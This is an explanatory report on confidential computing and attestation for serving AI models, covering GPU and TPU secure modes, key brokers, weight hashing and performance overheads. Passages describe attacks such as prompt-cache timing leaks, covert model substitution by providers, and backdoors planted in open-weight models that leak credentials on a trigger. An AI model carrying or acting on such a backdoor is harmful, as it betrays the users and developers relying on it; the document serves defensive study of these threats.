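# Verifiable and tamper-resistant AI deployment: secure execution, cryptographic proof and hardware monitoring

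## What must be trusted when an AI model runs

Most people who use a large AI model send their prompts to a company's data centre, and they usually have to trust the company about which model wrote the reply, what happened to the prompt and how much computation they are being charged for. Developers who run their models on rented machines are in a similar position, and so are governments that want to know what a large cluster of AI chips is doing. Verifiable and tamper-resistant deployment covers the techniques that would let these people check. They include isolated areas inside chips, signed reports of the software a machine has loaded, mathematical proofs of a computation, statistical tests of replies, and sensors that monitor the hardware.

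*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), an early statement of the problem, called on AI developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can count for or against. One of its examples was a cloud service that saves money by running a weaker model than it advertises.

### From the prompt to the reply

Suppose a user asks a hosted model to summarise a medical letter. The application adds its own instructions to the letter, encrypts everything and sends it to the provider's entry point, called a gateway, which checks the account and counts tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill. A reseller may relay the traffic between the application and the provider. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *From Models to Services*, a survey of 120 security studies, that a reseller's customer cannot verify which model answers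 unless somebody adds a mechanism for it. The provider's systems then decrypt the message. Biderman, Narayan and Ré point out in *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) that messages normally sit in the cloud as plain text from then on.

Serving software then passes the request to the model. The model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies that file has the model, and anyone who alters it can change how the model behaves. Model files can also carry malicious code. Zhou and colleagues report that a scan of Hugging Face, a public model repository, found 91 malicious models that execute code as they load. The serving software decides which weights answer the request and at what numerical precision, and it can log all requests and responses. It also pools many customers' work to save money, which can leak information from one customer to another. An audit of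 17 commercial providers in late 2024 found that eight cached prompts and seven of those shared the cache across users. A request that begins like a cached one is answered faster, so one customer can test guesses about another's prompt by timing the responses.

The serving software runs on an operating system, whose core, the kernel, can read the memory of any ordinary program. Rented machines have another layer below that, the hypervisor, which divides one physical computer into several virtual ones and can normally read the memory of all of them. Firmware, which sits lower still, is the code that chips run as they start up, before any operating system loads. Someone who replaces the firmware may be able to switch on debugging functions that the layers above treat as off.

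The processor copies the letter and the weights to an accelerator, a chip such as a GPU or TPU that does most of a model's arithmetic. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), a white paper by a security company and the developer of the Claude models, lists the accelerator's memory dumps and performance counters among the ways around its protections. Large models need several accelerators, and someone with physical access could read or change the traffic between them. An attacker can sometimes recover the contents of memory after cutting the power (a cold boot attack), or flip bits in one row by rapidly and repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. The factory may also have built a chip that differs from the design. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the known countermeasures and finds none sufficient alone.

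### Who distrusts whom

The developer trained the model and usually owns the weights. The operator controls the machine, including its host software. The user owns the medical letter. A regulator, or an auditor working for one, wants to know whether they all follow the rules. Any party that wants evidence about what the machine runs is a verifier. One company often has two of these roles, as when a developer hosts its own model.

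In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, each of the three commercial parties treats the other two as possible attackers. The developer fears that the operator will copy the weights, and the user fears that either of them will read or keep the letter. The operator worries about files and code from outside, which it runs on machines that many customers share. Regulators have a different concern. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that chip security has mostly protected a device's user from outsiders, whereas a regulator who monitors AI chips must allow for attacks by the users. Chip owners also have reason to distrust the regulator, since monitoring could leak trade secrets or turn into surveillance.

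It is hard to say how much of the suspicion of operators is deserved. The best-known measurement, from mid-2024, tested 31 endpoints at which nine commercial providers served four Llama models. At 11 of them, the distribution of outputs differed from that of the weights Meta had released. This doesn't prove fraud, because a provider may have compressed the model for speed or misconfigured it. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which covers gateways that resell many vendors' models, also treats misconfiguration and cost control as possible explanations alongside misrepresentation. Deliberate substitution would also be harder to detect if a provider did it only occasionally. *API-TAIL* (2026) models an endpoint that answers each request with a cheaper substitute with probability ρ and with the advertised model otherwise, so at ρ = 0.05, 95% of replies are genuine on average.

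### Confidentiality, integrity and accountability

These parties want different things, which discussions of "secure AI" often conflate. Confidentiality means nobody reads the weights or the prompts without permission. Integrity means the declared model runs unaltered. Accountability means an outsider can tell what the hardware is doing, for instance whether a cluster is answering users or training a new model.

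Zhou and colleagues give integrity a precise form from the customer's side. Let M* be the model the customer contracted for and S whatever actually answers. For every request x in the agreed workload, they require

$$D(S(x), M^*(x)) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad c(S,x) = \pi(\tau_S(x)).$$

S(x) and M*(x) are probability distributions over complete responses, since the same model can answer one prompt in many ways. D is an agreed measure of the distance between the distributions, and ε allows for harmless numerical differences between chips or between batches of requests. The second condition requires the charge c to equal the published price π for the number of tokens τ that the service actually used. A customer who sees only single replies cannot detect a breach of either condition. Billing is even harder to check for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden tokens, which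 often outnumber those in the visible answer by more than ten to one.

A machine can meet one goal and fail another. For example, a server with perfectly encrypted memory may be running the wrong model. When the model is openly released and the prompt is public, nothing needs to be kept secret, but the user may still want proof that the right weights produced the answer. A regulator might be able to tell from a power meter that a training run is under way, but not which model received a given user's prompt. Accountability is also in tension with confidentiality, because it requires some information to leave the chip. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists both the verification of computing workloads and anti-tamper hardware as unsolved problems.

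### Hashes, signatures and encryption

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 384 bits for SHA-384. Changing a single bit of the input yields an unrelated result, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct two inputs with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a weights file, and anyone with a copy can check that its hash matches. When a machine hashes its software and configuration at start-up, engineers call the result a measurement. It identifies what the machine loaded but does not guarantee what is in memory an hour later.

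A signer creates a digital signature with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the private key's holder signed exactly that message. In remote attestation, a chip signs its own measurements and sends them to a verifier elsewhere. This works only if the private key stays secret, because an attacker who extracts it can sign false measurements that pass every check. The component on which all later checks depend, usually a key and some boot code fixed in silicon, is called the root of trust.

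Encryption scrambles data so that only a key holder can read it. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* distinguishes data at rest, in transit and in use. Encrypting the weights at rest, on disk, protects them from a thief who lacks the key, so their safety depends on who can use the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over a developer's cloud administration account, finds the encrypted weights, edits one access policy and has the cloud's own key service decrypt them.

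Encryption in transit hides the content of messages crossing the network, but not necessarily their size. Assistants that stream their replies have sent one token per packet, and researchers who trained a model on packet lengths alone reconstructed 29% of the responses and inferred the topic of 55%.

Data in use is the hardest to protect, because an ordinary chip can multiply the letter and the weights only if both are unencrypted. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by doing the arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but it is very slow. *OpenPcc* (2026) gives a speed of about 0.2 tokens per second for one such system running on GPUs, at which a 300-token summary of the letter would take 25 minutes. Multi-party computation, which splits the work among computers so that none of them sees the whole input, took about five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model in an evaluation that Zhou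 and colleagues cite.

### Trusted execution environments

The practical alternative is to decrypt the data only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer whose hardware keeps code and data isolated from the machine's operator. The operating system's kernel cannot read the TEE's memory. Debugging functions are off inside the TEE, and it can produce a signed statement of the code it is running. In many designs, a memory encryption engine encrypts data on its way out to memory and decrypts it when the processor needs it. The isolation has to come from hardware because other kernel components can disable a software guard inside the kernel.

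Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX had little memory and needed specially written programs. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* traces the move to confidential virtual machines, which put a whole virtual machine inside the TEE. General applications can then run there with their contents hidden from the operator.

A TEE reduces the number of things users must trust, but several remain. The program inside still sees the decrypted data and could leak it. The manufacturer must be honest and keep its signing keys safe. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) adds that users must trust anyone with physical access to the chip not to tamper with it. Customers also need the provider's cooperation to turn on a TEE and check its signed statement, so TEEs help only when providers are willing to let others verify them.

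In 2020, Brundage and colleagues found that secure enclaves, their usual term for TEEs, were available only on commodity hardware, meaning chips not specialised for machine learning, while demanding models were moving to specialised accelerators. Each new accelerator design would need fresh investment in security, which is expensive when generations are short and production runs small. They recommended that industry and academia develop hardware security features for AI accelerators, or at least settle on good practice for using secure hardware in machine learning. They saw special promise in guaranteeing that a model would never leave a particular chip. Some accelerators, including NVIDIA's H100, now ship with hardware security features, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Google's TPUs still lacked them in October 2025, according to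 Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*.

### Tampering, and how hard the adversary tries

O'Gara and colleagues define four terms for how hardware handles physical interference. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but does nothing to stop it. Tamper-resistant hardware raises the cost of an attack beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers, though not all. Tamper-responsive hardware ("tamper-respondent" in their text) reacts when it detects interference, for example by erasing its keys if somebody opens the enclosure. They reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the means to defeat. A claim that hardware is tamper-resistant therefore means little unless it specifies which attackers could not afford to break it.

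Researchers who study hardware mechanisms grade adversaries on a scale from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. An example is a hosting company that would swap in a cheaper model if it only had to change one line in a configuration file, but would never open up a server that an auditor might inspect.

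Covert adversaries will spend substantial sums but want to stay hidden. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a design for blocking unauthorised use of AI chips, covers one such adversary, a secret billion-dollar project outside any government that tries to unlock thousands of chips. Open adversaries spend very heavily and do not care who notices. The design's most ambitious case is an open adversary, a state that holds the chips and tries to unlock them.

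The level of attacker determines which defence is worth having. Tamper-evidence may be enough against a covert adversary if inspectors can visit occasionally, but a state acting openly has no reason to fear detection. Commercial products were mostly built to resist weaker attackers. CNAS observed in 2024 that their makers do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still gives much the same assessment of TEEs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) judges the security features of current and next-generation AI chips unlikely to be robust, and warns that fixing a flaw in them could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

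## Secure execution environments for AI accelerators

When a language model runs entirely on a server's main processor, a confidential virtual machine can protect the whole computation. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters this way on Intel chips. Bigger models and heavier traffic need accelerators, which are separate devices with their own memory. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that other devices don't have, so an accelerator cannot read the prompt and weights directly from it.

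A trusted execution environment (TEE) on the processor alone leaves the model exposed both on the way to the GPU and inside it. Software in the virtual machine can encrypt data before sending it to a disk or network card, which stores or forwards the ciphertext without needing the key, but a GPU has to do arithmetic on the data. As Gu, Valdez and colleagues explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the weights and prompts must end up unencrypted in the GPU's own memory. They travel there over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on devices, and an operator who controls the host can watch or alter that traffic.

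### Two ways to include an accelerator

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs. In the first, the accelerator has its own TEE. The accelerator receives encrypted weights and prompts, decrypts them into private memory and encrypts the output before sending it back. Like other TEEs, this one disables debugging and can attest to its own state.

This native design comes in two versions. In the first, only the accelerator can access the decryption key, and the host passes along data it cannot read. The host's processor needs no TEE, but it cannot process the prompt. In the second, a TEE on the host's processor decrypts the data, processes it and encrypts it again for the accelerator. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs use the second version and depend on a confidential virtual machine built on Intel or AMD technology.

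The second design is a bridge from a processor's TEE to an ordinary accelerator. The processor or the hypervisor ensures that only the TEE can reach the accelerator, for instance by letting only certain processor cores communicate with it. A simpler option treats the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the TEE, but requires trusting the operating system and services inside it. Data still travels unencrypted from processor to accelerator, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight". They would also want encrypted memory, isolation within the accelerator and a way to disable its debugging features. The accelerator's maker has to provide some of these protections.

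### How NVIDIA's design works

NVIDIA introduced the first commercial confidential GPU with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It has published overviews of the design but few details. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University worked out much of the rest from patents, the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver and the traffic between the driver and the chip. Their server had eight H100s, but at the time confidential mode could assign only one to a virtual machine.

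The design assumes an attacker who controls the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor, and who can tap PCIe and load new firmware onto the GPU. It does not cover denial of service, since whoever controls the host can switch the machine off. It also does not cover attackers who open the chip's package to probe the memory inside.

The operator first starts a confidential virtual machine. The hypervisor then assigns the GPU to the virtual machine, where NVIDIA's driver controls it. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine therefore gains control of the GPU too.

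The next step is secure boot, in which each piece of firmware must carry a valid signature before it runs. The GPU contains several small security processors that start in sequence. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. Boot code fixed in the chip verifies the FSP's firmware, and on some boards a separate root-of-trust chip also verifies it. The driver then gives the FSP the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the rest of the GPU. The operator could have changed this firmware while it was in unprotected memory, so the FSP copies it and verifies the signature before letting it run. The GSP's first piece of firmware then loads and checks a larger second piece. SEC2, a processor designed for confidential computing, starts last. According to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 switches the GPU into confidential mode and produces the attestation report that software in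 the virtual machine checks.

The driver and the GSP also agree on a shared secret through SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted sessions. Both sides derive all their working keys from this secret. Gu and colleagues list six keys for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines, the units that move data in and out of GPU memory. An H100 has eight logical copy engines, each with separate keys for the two directions of transfer and for two software privilege levels (8 × 2 × 2 = 32). A counter advances with every message, so a replayed message fails its integrity check.

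Most of the GPU's memory becomes a "compute protected region". A firewall on the PCIe side blocks the host from accessing this region and most of the GPU's control registers. Inside the GPU, a computing unit that has accessed the protected region loses access to all memory outside it, so a program cannot copy secrets to memory the host can read. The copy engines move data in and out of the region, encrypting what leaves and decrypting and checking what enters. The GSP can also move data in both directions using its own keys, and SEC2 can fetch encrypted data and decrypt it into the region.

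Software in the virtual machine would then encrypt a prompt and write the ciphertext to a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which both the GPU and the operator can read. A copy engine would fetch the ciphertext over PCIe, check that nobody had altered it and decrypt it into the protected region. The reply would take the same route in reverse. When the driver frees GPU memory, it sends SEC2 a signed command to overwrite the old contents.

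### What NVIDIA has not documented

NVIDIA's accounts differ on which processor in the chip sets up confidential mode and performs attestation. In a 2023 talk, NVIDIA staff said the FSP does both, but in the company's patents SEC2 does. Gu and colleagues think this does not affect security, because both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

The researchers worry more about the control registers that stay visible to the host. They wrote a program that reads the whole 16-megabyte register space of an H100 in four-byte steps, which takes about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, all but 1,042 locations returned zero. NVIDIA has not published what these remaining registers do, and the researchers ask it to explain why the host needs them.

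The team also traced six paths by which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU. Five of them run through driver code that outsiders can inspect, and these were mostly but not completely protected. For example, the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GSP but leaves the queue's metadata unencrypted. A hostile host could watch the queue and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing the queue's pointers. SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, for reasons the team could not establish, so it sends unprotected signals when a memory wipe has finished. The team reported these findings to NVIDIA.

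None of the leaks exposed weights or prompts, but those travel mainly on the sixth path, through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, whose relevant parts are closed-source. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA fetch the encryption keys and had to infer the rest, including the route described above. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, later copied 8.25 GiB out of a newer GPU and counted 8.44 GiB passing through the decryption library, which is good evidence that bulk data crosses PCIe encrypted. It doesn't settle how CUDA treats smaller items, such as the settings each GPU program starts with.

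### Links and memory in Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

Large models run on several GPUs at once, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Hopper GPUs, including the H100, do not encrypt NVLink traffic. Newer software lets one confidential virtual machine use several H100s, but Gu and colleagues note that this mode encrypts only PCIe traffic and leaves NVLink unencrypted to preserve speed. Anyone able to tap the NVLink connections could read or change the data sent between GPUs.

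Gu and colleagues wrote only that NVLink encryption was expected in the next generation, Blackwell. In a post with benchmark results, NVIDIA now lists it for up to eight GPUs in its B200 and B300 servers, and Asad and Grunseid measured its effect on speed.

The sources disagree about whether high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the memory inside the GPU's own package, is encrypted. Chrapek and colleagues say that the H100 leaves it unencrypted and that Blackwell's B100 encrypts it. NVIDIA's benchmark post does not mention HBM encryption, and its product page for confidential computing describes GPU memory as protected without saying how. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, but their detailed list of what confidential mode encrypts includes only PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink. They also found HBM performance unaffected, whereas Chrapek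 and colleagues had expected memory encryption to slow Blackwell down noticeably. It is safer to assume that HBM is unencrypted and relies on access controls and the difficulty of opening the package. These protections may be enough against an operator who attacks through software. They may not be enough against a state with a chip laboratory, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks.

| Generation | Largest confidential group | Links between GPUs | Memory in the GPU package |
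|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | One GPU at first, several with newer software | Not encrypted | Not encrypted, according to Chrapek and colleagues |
| Blackwell | 8 GPUs | Encrypted | Sources disagree |
| Rubin | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Inside the protected domain | Described as protected, method not given |

Rubin, the third generation, extends the security boundary to a whole rack. NVIDIA's product page describes a single security domain that spans 72 GPUs, 36 Vera processors and the connections among them. A model too large for eight GPUs could run entirely within that domain.

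The staging buffers may eventually disappear. TDISP, a newer industry standard, lets a processor admit a verified device into the confidential virtual machine, so that the device can read protected memory directly over an encrypted link. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA have announced or begun work on this. According to driver release notes cited by Gu and colleagues, Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers in early 2026.

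### Google's TPU 8tx

Google's TPUs had no comparable protection until the company announced the TPU 8tx on 9 November 2026. AMD, which supplies the host processors, calls it the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. The host processor verifies each TPU's identity and security settings before granting it direct access to protected memory. This appears to be the native design, without NVIDIA's staging buffers. AMD says that prompts, weights and intermediate data stay encrypted in the processor's memory and in transit, but it promises only "hardware isolation" while the TPU is computing. This leaves the same doubt about the TPU's on-package memory as about NVIDIA's.

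According to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, the 8tx uses the same silicon as the TPU 8t, a training chip Google announced in April, but replaces Google's Arm-based Axion processor with an AMD one. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* suggests that Google switched because all the confidential virtual machines it supports run on AMD or Intel processors.

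Google claims a near-zero performance penalty, but outsiders have little information to test this against. TechRadar found that Google had not published key security details and that its documentation still stated that TPUs cannot be attached to confidential virtual machines. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists the 8tx as "Coming soon". Google also plans to let selected customers install it in their own data centres. Google wouldn't control those buildings, so protecting the weights there would depend more on the hardware.

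### What confidential mode costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, made the most detailed measurements. They ran each workload twice on one server with eight B200 GPUs, using the same disks and model files, and changed only whether the GPUs and the virtual machine were in confidential mode. They did not test security or include start-up and attestation time.

Secure execution reduced inference throughput by about 1–3% when the software was well configured. MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model that uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, lost 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. With the serving software left as shipped, throughput fell by 30–40%. Training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower.

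Most of the difference between good and bad configurations comes from the traffic between the processor and the GPU. To generate a token, the processor tells the GPU to run a series of small programs called kernels (unrelated to an operating system's kernel). In confidential mode, each kernel launch passes through an encrypted command channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per launch with the mode off and 15.7 with it on.

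They then built a synthetic decode step that imitates generating one more token for each of eight requests. It has 36 layers with five matrix multiplications each, plus an output layer, and needs about 181 launches. They ran it both with separate launches and with the whole step captured in one CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of GPU operations.

| Synthetic decode step | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Slowdown |
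|---|---|---|---|
| Separate launches | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41× |
| One CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04× |

For separate launches, the predicted and measured extra times are

$$181 \times 12\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2.2\ \text{ms} \quad \text{and} \quad 6{,}358 - 2{,}644 = 3{,}714\ \mu\text{s} \approx 3.7\ \text{ms}.$$

Asad and Grunseid don't explain the missing 1.5 ms, but they call 12 µs a floor. When they repeated the test with eight GPUs in confidential mode, they measured about 31 µs per launch. If launches account for the whole slowdown of the synthetic step, each one took about 20.5 µs longer, which is between those two figures.

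The CUDA graph result supports the idea that launches cause the extra time. The GPU still does all the arithmetic, but the CPU submits the recorded sequence once instead of sending 181 separate commands through the encrypted channel, and the extra time falls from 3,714 µs to 89 µs. Encryption evidently adds almost nothing to the computation itself.

Real servers rarely capture a whole step as a single graph. vLLM, a popular serving program, splits the graph at every attention layer and makes about 185 submissions per step. Its throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second in confidential mode when running a 9-billion-parameter model on one B200. With eight requests per step, each step took 2.28 ms longer, close to the 2.22 ms predicted for 185 submissions at 12 µs each. The rule therefore fits a real server better than the synthetic program. The added time per step is fixed, so it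 is a smaller share of the total when the server handles more requests at once.

A second delay explains the 30–40% losses. Servers normally copy each new token back to the processor while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode, the copy goes through the staging buffer and holds up the scheduler, so the GPU sits idle. With the unmodified serving program SGLang and an 8-billion-parameter model, GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57% at 64 simultaneous requests, and throughput fell by 39%. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker thread. On a patched server, a 72-billion-parameter model showed no measurable loss in most tests and a 6.5% loss in the worst. When they wrote in June 2026, the popular serving programs did not include this fix by default, so a customer who simply turns on confidential mode may well see the larger losses.

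Software cannot eliminate the slowdown from encrypting NVLink. Asad and Grunseid put the loss for collective operations, in which all the GPUs combine their results, at about 10%, but their bandwidth figures for the most common such operation imply a 16% drop, from 185 GB/s to 156 GB/s. The effect on users depends on the workload, because processing the prompt causes a burst of traffic between GPUs, while generating the reply causes little at each step. On eight GPUs, MiniMax lost 14.4% of its throughput with 256-token replies and 1.1% with 2,048-token replies. Single runs are noisy, though, and another run at the longer length lost 4.8%.

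Training relies heavily on these exchanges, and they account for all of its slowdown. The 10–13% figure excludes the worst case, a 24% increase in time per step for a 41-billion-parameter model trained in FP8. This 8-bit number format speeds up the arithmetic but not the encrypted communication.

### How other measurements compare

NVIDIA's own figures are close to these when the workloads match. In its tests of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on B300 GPUs with patched software, throughput fell by 1.0–7.5% across 14 combinations of load and prompt length. Only two of the 14 reached the "up to 98%" of normal performance that the company advertises. With 1,024-token prompts and replies and 32 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 6.3%. Asad and Grunseid measured drops of 5.2% and 7.0% in two runs with the same lengths and load, though on a different model and chip. Their headline loss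 of 1–3% for multi-GPU serving is therefore partly due to their choice of longer replies.

Chrapek and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on older hardware, a rented H100, and found that it lost 4–8% of its throughput. The losses were smaller with larger batches and longer prompts. Asad and Grunseid recorded a one-third loss, and both teams used vLLM. It is unclear why the results differ so much, but the teams used different models, GPUs and versions of vLLM.

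For models that fit on one CPU, Chrapek and colleagues report that confidential inference without a GPU reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased latency by less than 20%. When the work ran on two CPUs, the throughput loss with Intel's confidential virtual machines rose to 12–24%, partly because the software placed data in the wrong CPU's memory. SGX, Intel's older design, had overheads of up to 230%. At small batch sizes, a confidential H100 GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a confidential virtual machine on a CPU, but the costs were about equal at a batch size of 128.

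None of these tests covers a model that runs across several servers, as the largest models often do. In ordinary clusters, network cards can write directly to GPU memory. Confidential mode on the B200 blocks this, so data must pass through the CPU and its staging buffers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect. For H100s, Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of about 3 GB/s between confidential machines, compared with 40 GB/s between ordinary ones.

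## Attestation and the release of model keys

Confidential mode protects a developer's weights only if the machine that receives them has the mode switched on and runs software the developer has approved. The developer usually can't check this in person, so it sends the weights encrypted and withholds the key until the machine has produced evidence that both conditions are met.

Suppose the developer of a proprietary model lets a hospital run it on the hospital's own server to summarise medical letters. The hospital is then both the operator and the user.

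### From the encrypted file to the running model

The developer sends the encrypted file to the hospital, which can keep it on any disk. The key goes to a key broker, a service that releases keys only under a stated policy. The policy relies on reference values, which are the measurements of approved firmware and software. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, is drafting a common format for these values. The draft, IETF's *CoRIM* (2026), lists manufacturers, distributors and device owners as possible suppliers.

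When the hospital starts the confidential virtual machine, the platform measures the firmware, the kernel and the serving software as they load. The GPU's security processors measure its firmware separately. In the design described in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, an attestation agent inside the virtual machine then contacts the key broker and collects signed reports from the CPU and the GPU. The broker forwards the reports to an attestation service, which compares them with the reference values and may also use NVIDIA's or Intel's verification service. If everything matches, the broker gives the agent a token, which the agent exchanges for the model key. The serving software can then decrypt the weights in protected memory.

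The broker's decision comes down to a few comparisons. Let m be the measurements in a report, n a random number called a nonce, t a public key that the virtual machine has just created, and σ the chip's signature over all of these. The broker sent out its own nonce n₀ at the start and holds a set R of approved measurements. It releases the model key if

$$\sigma \text{ is valid for } (m, n, t), \qquad n = n_0, \qquad m \in R.$$

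The nonce stops the hospital from replaying a report it saved before somebody altered the software. The broker encrypts the model key with t, so the hospital's host software can carry the message to the virtual machine but cannot read it.

### When one byte changes

Suppose an administrator at the hospital changes one byte of the serving software to turn on a setting that logs every letter. The next time the machine starts, the software's measurement is no longer in R, so the broker withholds the key and the server cannot decrypt the model file. The same happens after a harmless security patch until somebody approves its measurement, because a hash does not show whether a change is good or bad.

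The refusal depends on a policy that covers the changed file. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists a critical August 2026 advisory from Edgeless Systems, whose Contrast software runs containers in confidential virtual machines. The policies that Contrast generated failed to detect some substituted software images.

It also depends on who can edit the policy. A broker that demands attestation would stop the intruder in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example, who only has to edit one access policy, unless the intruder could also add measurements to R. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* therefore separates the authority that releases keys from the host's administrator, but it lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats the design does not cover.

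A machine can also change after it receives the key. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* recommends treating the release as a renewable lease, which expires when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. The weights are in memory by then, so the developer presumably has to rely on the approved software to erase them.

### Measuring the weights

The start-up measurement may cover only the software, since the serving program loads the weights from disk afterwards. Microsoft points out that an approved runtime can load a poisoned model. Such models are not hard to make. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When triggered inside a coding tool, the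 model handed over the project's credentials. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor in another model by changing about 0.02% of its parameters.

Tests of a model's answers could easily miss changes like these, but the hash of the file would no longer match the publisher's. In joint guidance summarised in the same article, Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore tell companies to check the signature on a model file before they test how the model behaves. The serving software can make this check. If the measured configuration includes the expected hash of the weights, and the software rejects any file that doesn't match, the start-up measurement covers the weights indirectly.

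Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that hashing a 100 GB model on a CPU takes several minutes. They also estimate that hashing 10,000 models averaging 50 GB would take 50 to 100 hours, which works out to a faster 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. Even this shorter delay is a nuisance for an operator who starts new copies of a model whenever traffic rises.

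The usual hash functions work through a file in order, and each step needs the result of the one before. Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel Labs, instead split the file into chunks and have the GPU hash many of them at once. The software then combines the results in pairs. For four chunks with hashes h₁ to h₄, it computes

$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad h_{\text{root}} = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34}),$$

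where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and a change anywhere in the file changes the root. If fine-tuning alters one chunk out of 128, the software only has to hash that chunk again and recompute the seven values above it. Spoczynski and Melara say that this cuts the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. That is plausible, since moving 100 GB to the GPU at the 32 GB/s they give for PCIe 5.0 takes about three seconds.

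They also want to close the gap between checking the weights and using them. If the CPU hashes the weights and then copies them to the GPU, an attacker who controls the connection could alter them on the way. Hashing on the GPU avoids this only if the GPU keeps the copy it checked. For a model larger than the GPU's memory, their procedure deletes each chunk after hashing it, so the weights must be loaded again before the model can run. Their sample code for PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, has a similar weakness because it hashes the file and then reads it from disk a second time.

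It would be safer to copy the file into protected memory once, hash that copy and run the model from it. On NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, the CPU could do the hashing inside the virtual machine, because the transfer to the GPU is encrypted and checked. In Spoczynski and Melara's framework, hardware attestation of the hashing was still a planned feature that depended on Intel's TDX Connect technology.

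### What a hash is worth to a user

The developer in the example wrote the approved software and so knows what it does, but the hospital does not, even though the software reads its letters unencrypted. A matching measurement does not rule out bugs or deliberate leaks. If the software includes a safety filter, the measurement shows that the filter loaded, not that it works. NVIDIA says that confidential computing does not protect against malicious images from the model's provider, vulnerable inference code or applications that log their users' data. In NVIDIA's scheme, the hospital's main safeguard is control of the network paths by which data can leave the machine. The hospital can also ask to see the source code.

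Source code is useful as evidence only if the hospital can connect it to the measurement. A reproducible build makes this possible because anyone who compiles the published source gets the same bytes, and so the same hash. Few users will do this, but they can benefit from other people's checks if the operator cannot quietly run a different version for them. The operator therefore records every approved release in a public log that does not allow silent deletions, and the user's software rejects any machine whose measurements match no logged release. An operator who wanted to spy on one customer would then have to publish the version used to do it.

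Users also need to know that their prompts go to the machine that produced the report. Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, which documents an encrypted service from the Canadian model developer, explains one way to ensure this. Each confidential virtual machine creates a key pair, puts the public key in its attestation report and keeps the private key in protected memory. A proxy program on the customer's premises verifies the report and encrypts each prompt with the attested key. Cohere's load balancer, which distributes requests among the machines, receives only encrypted data.

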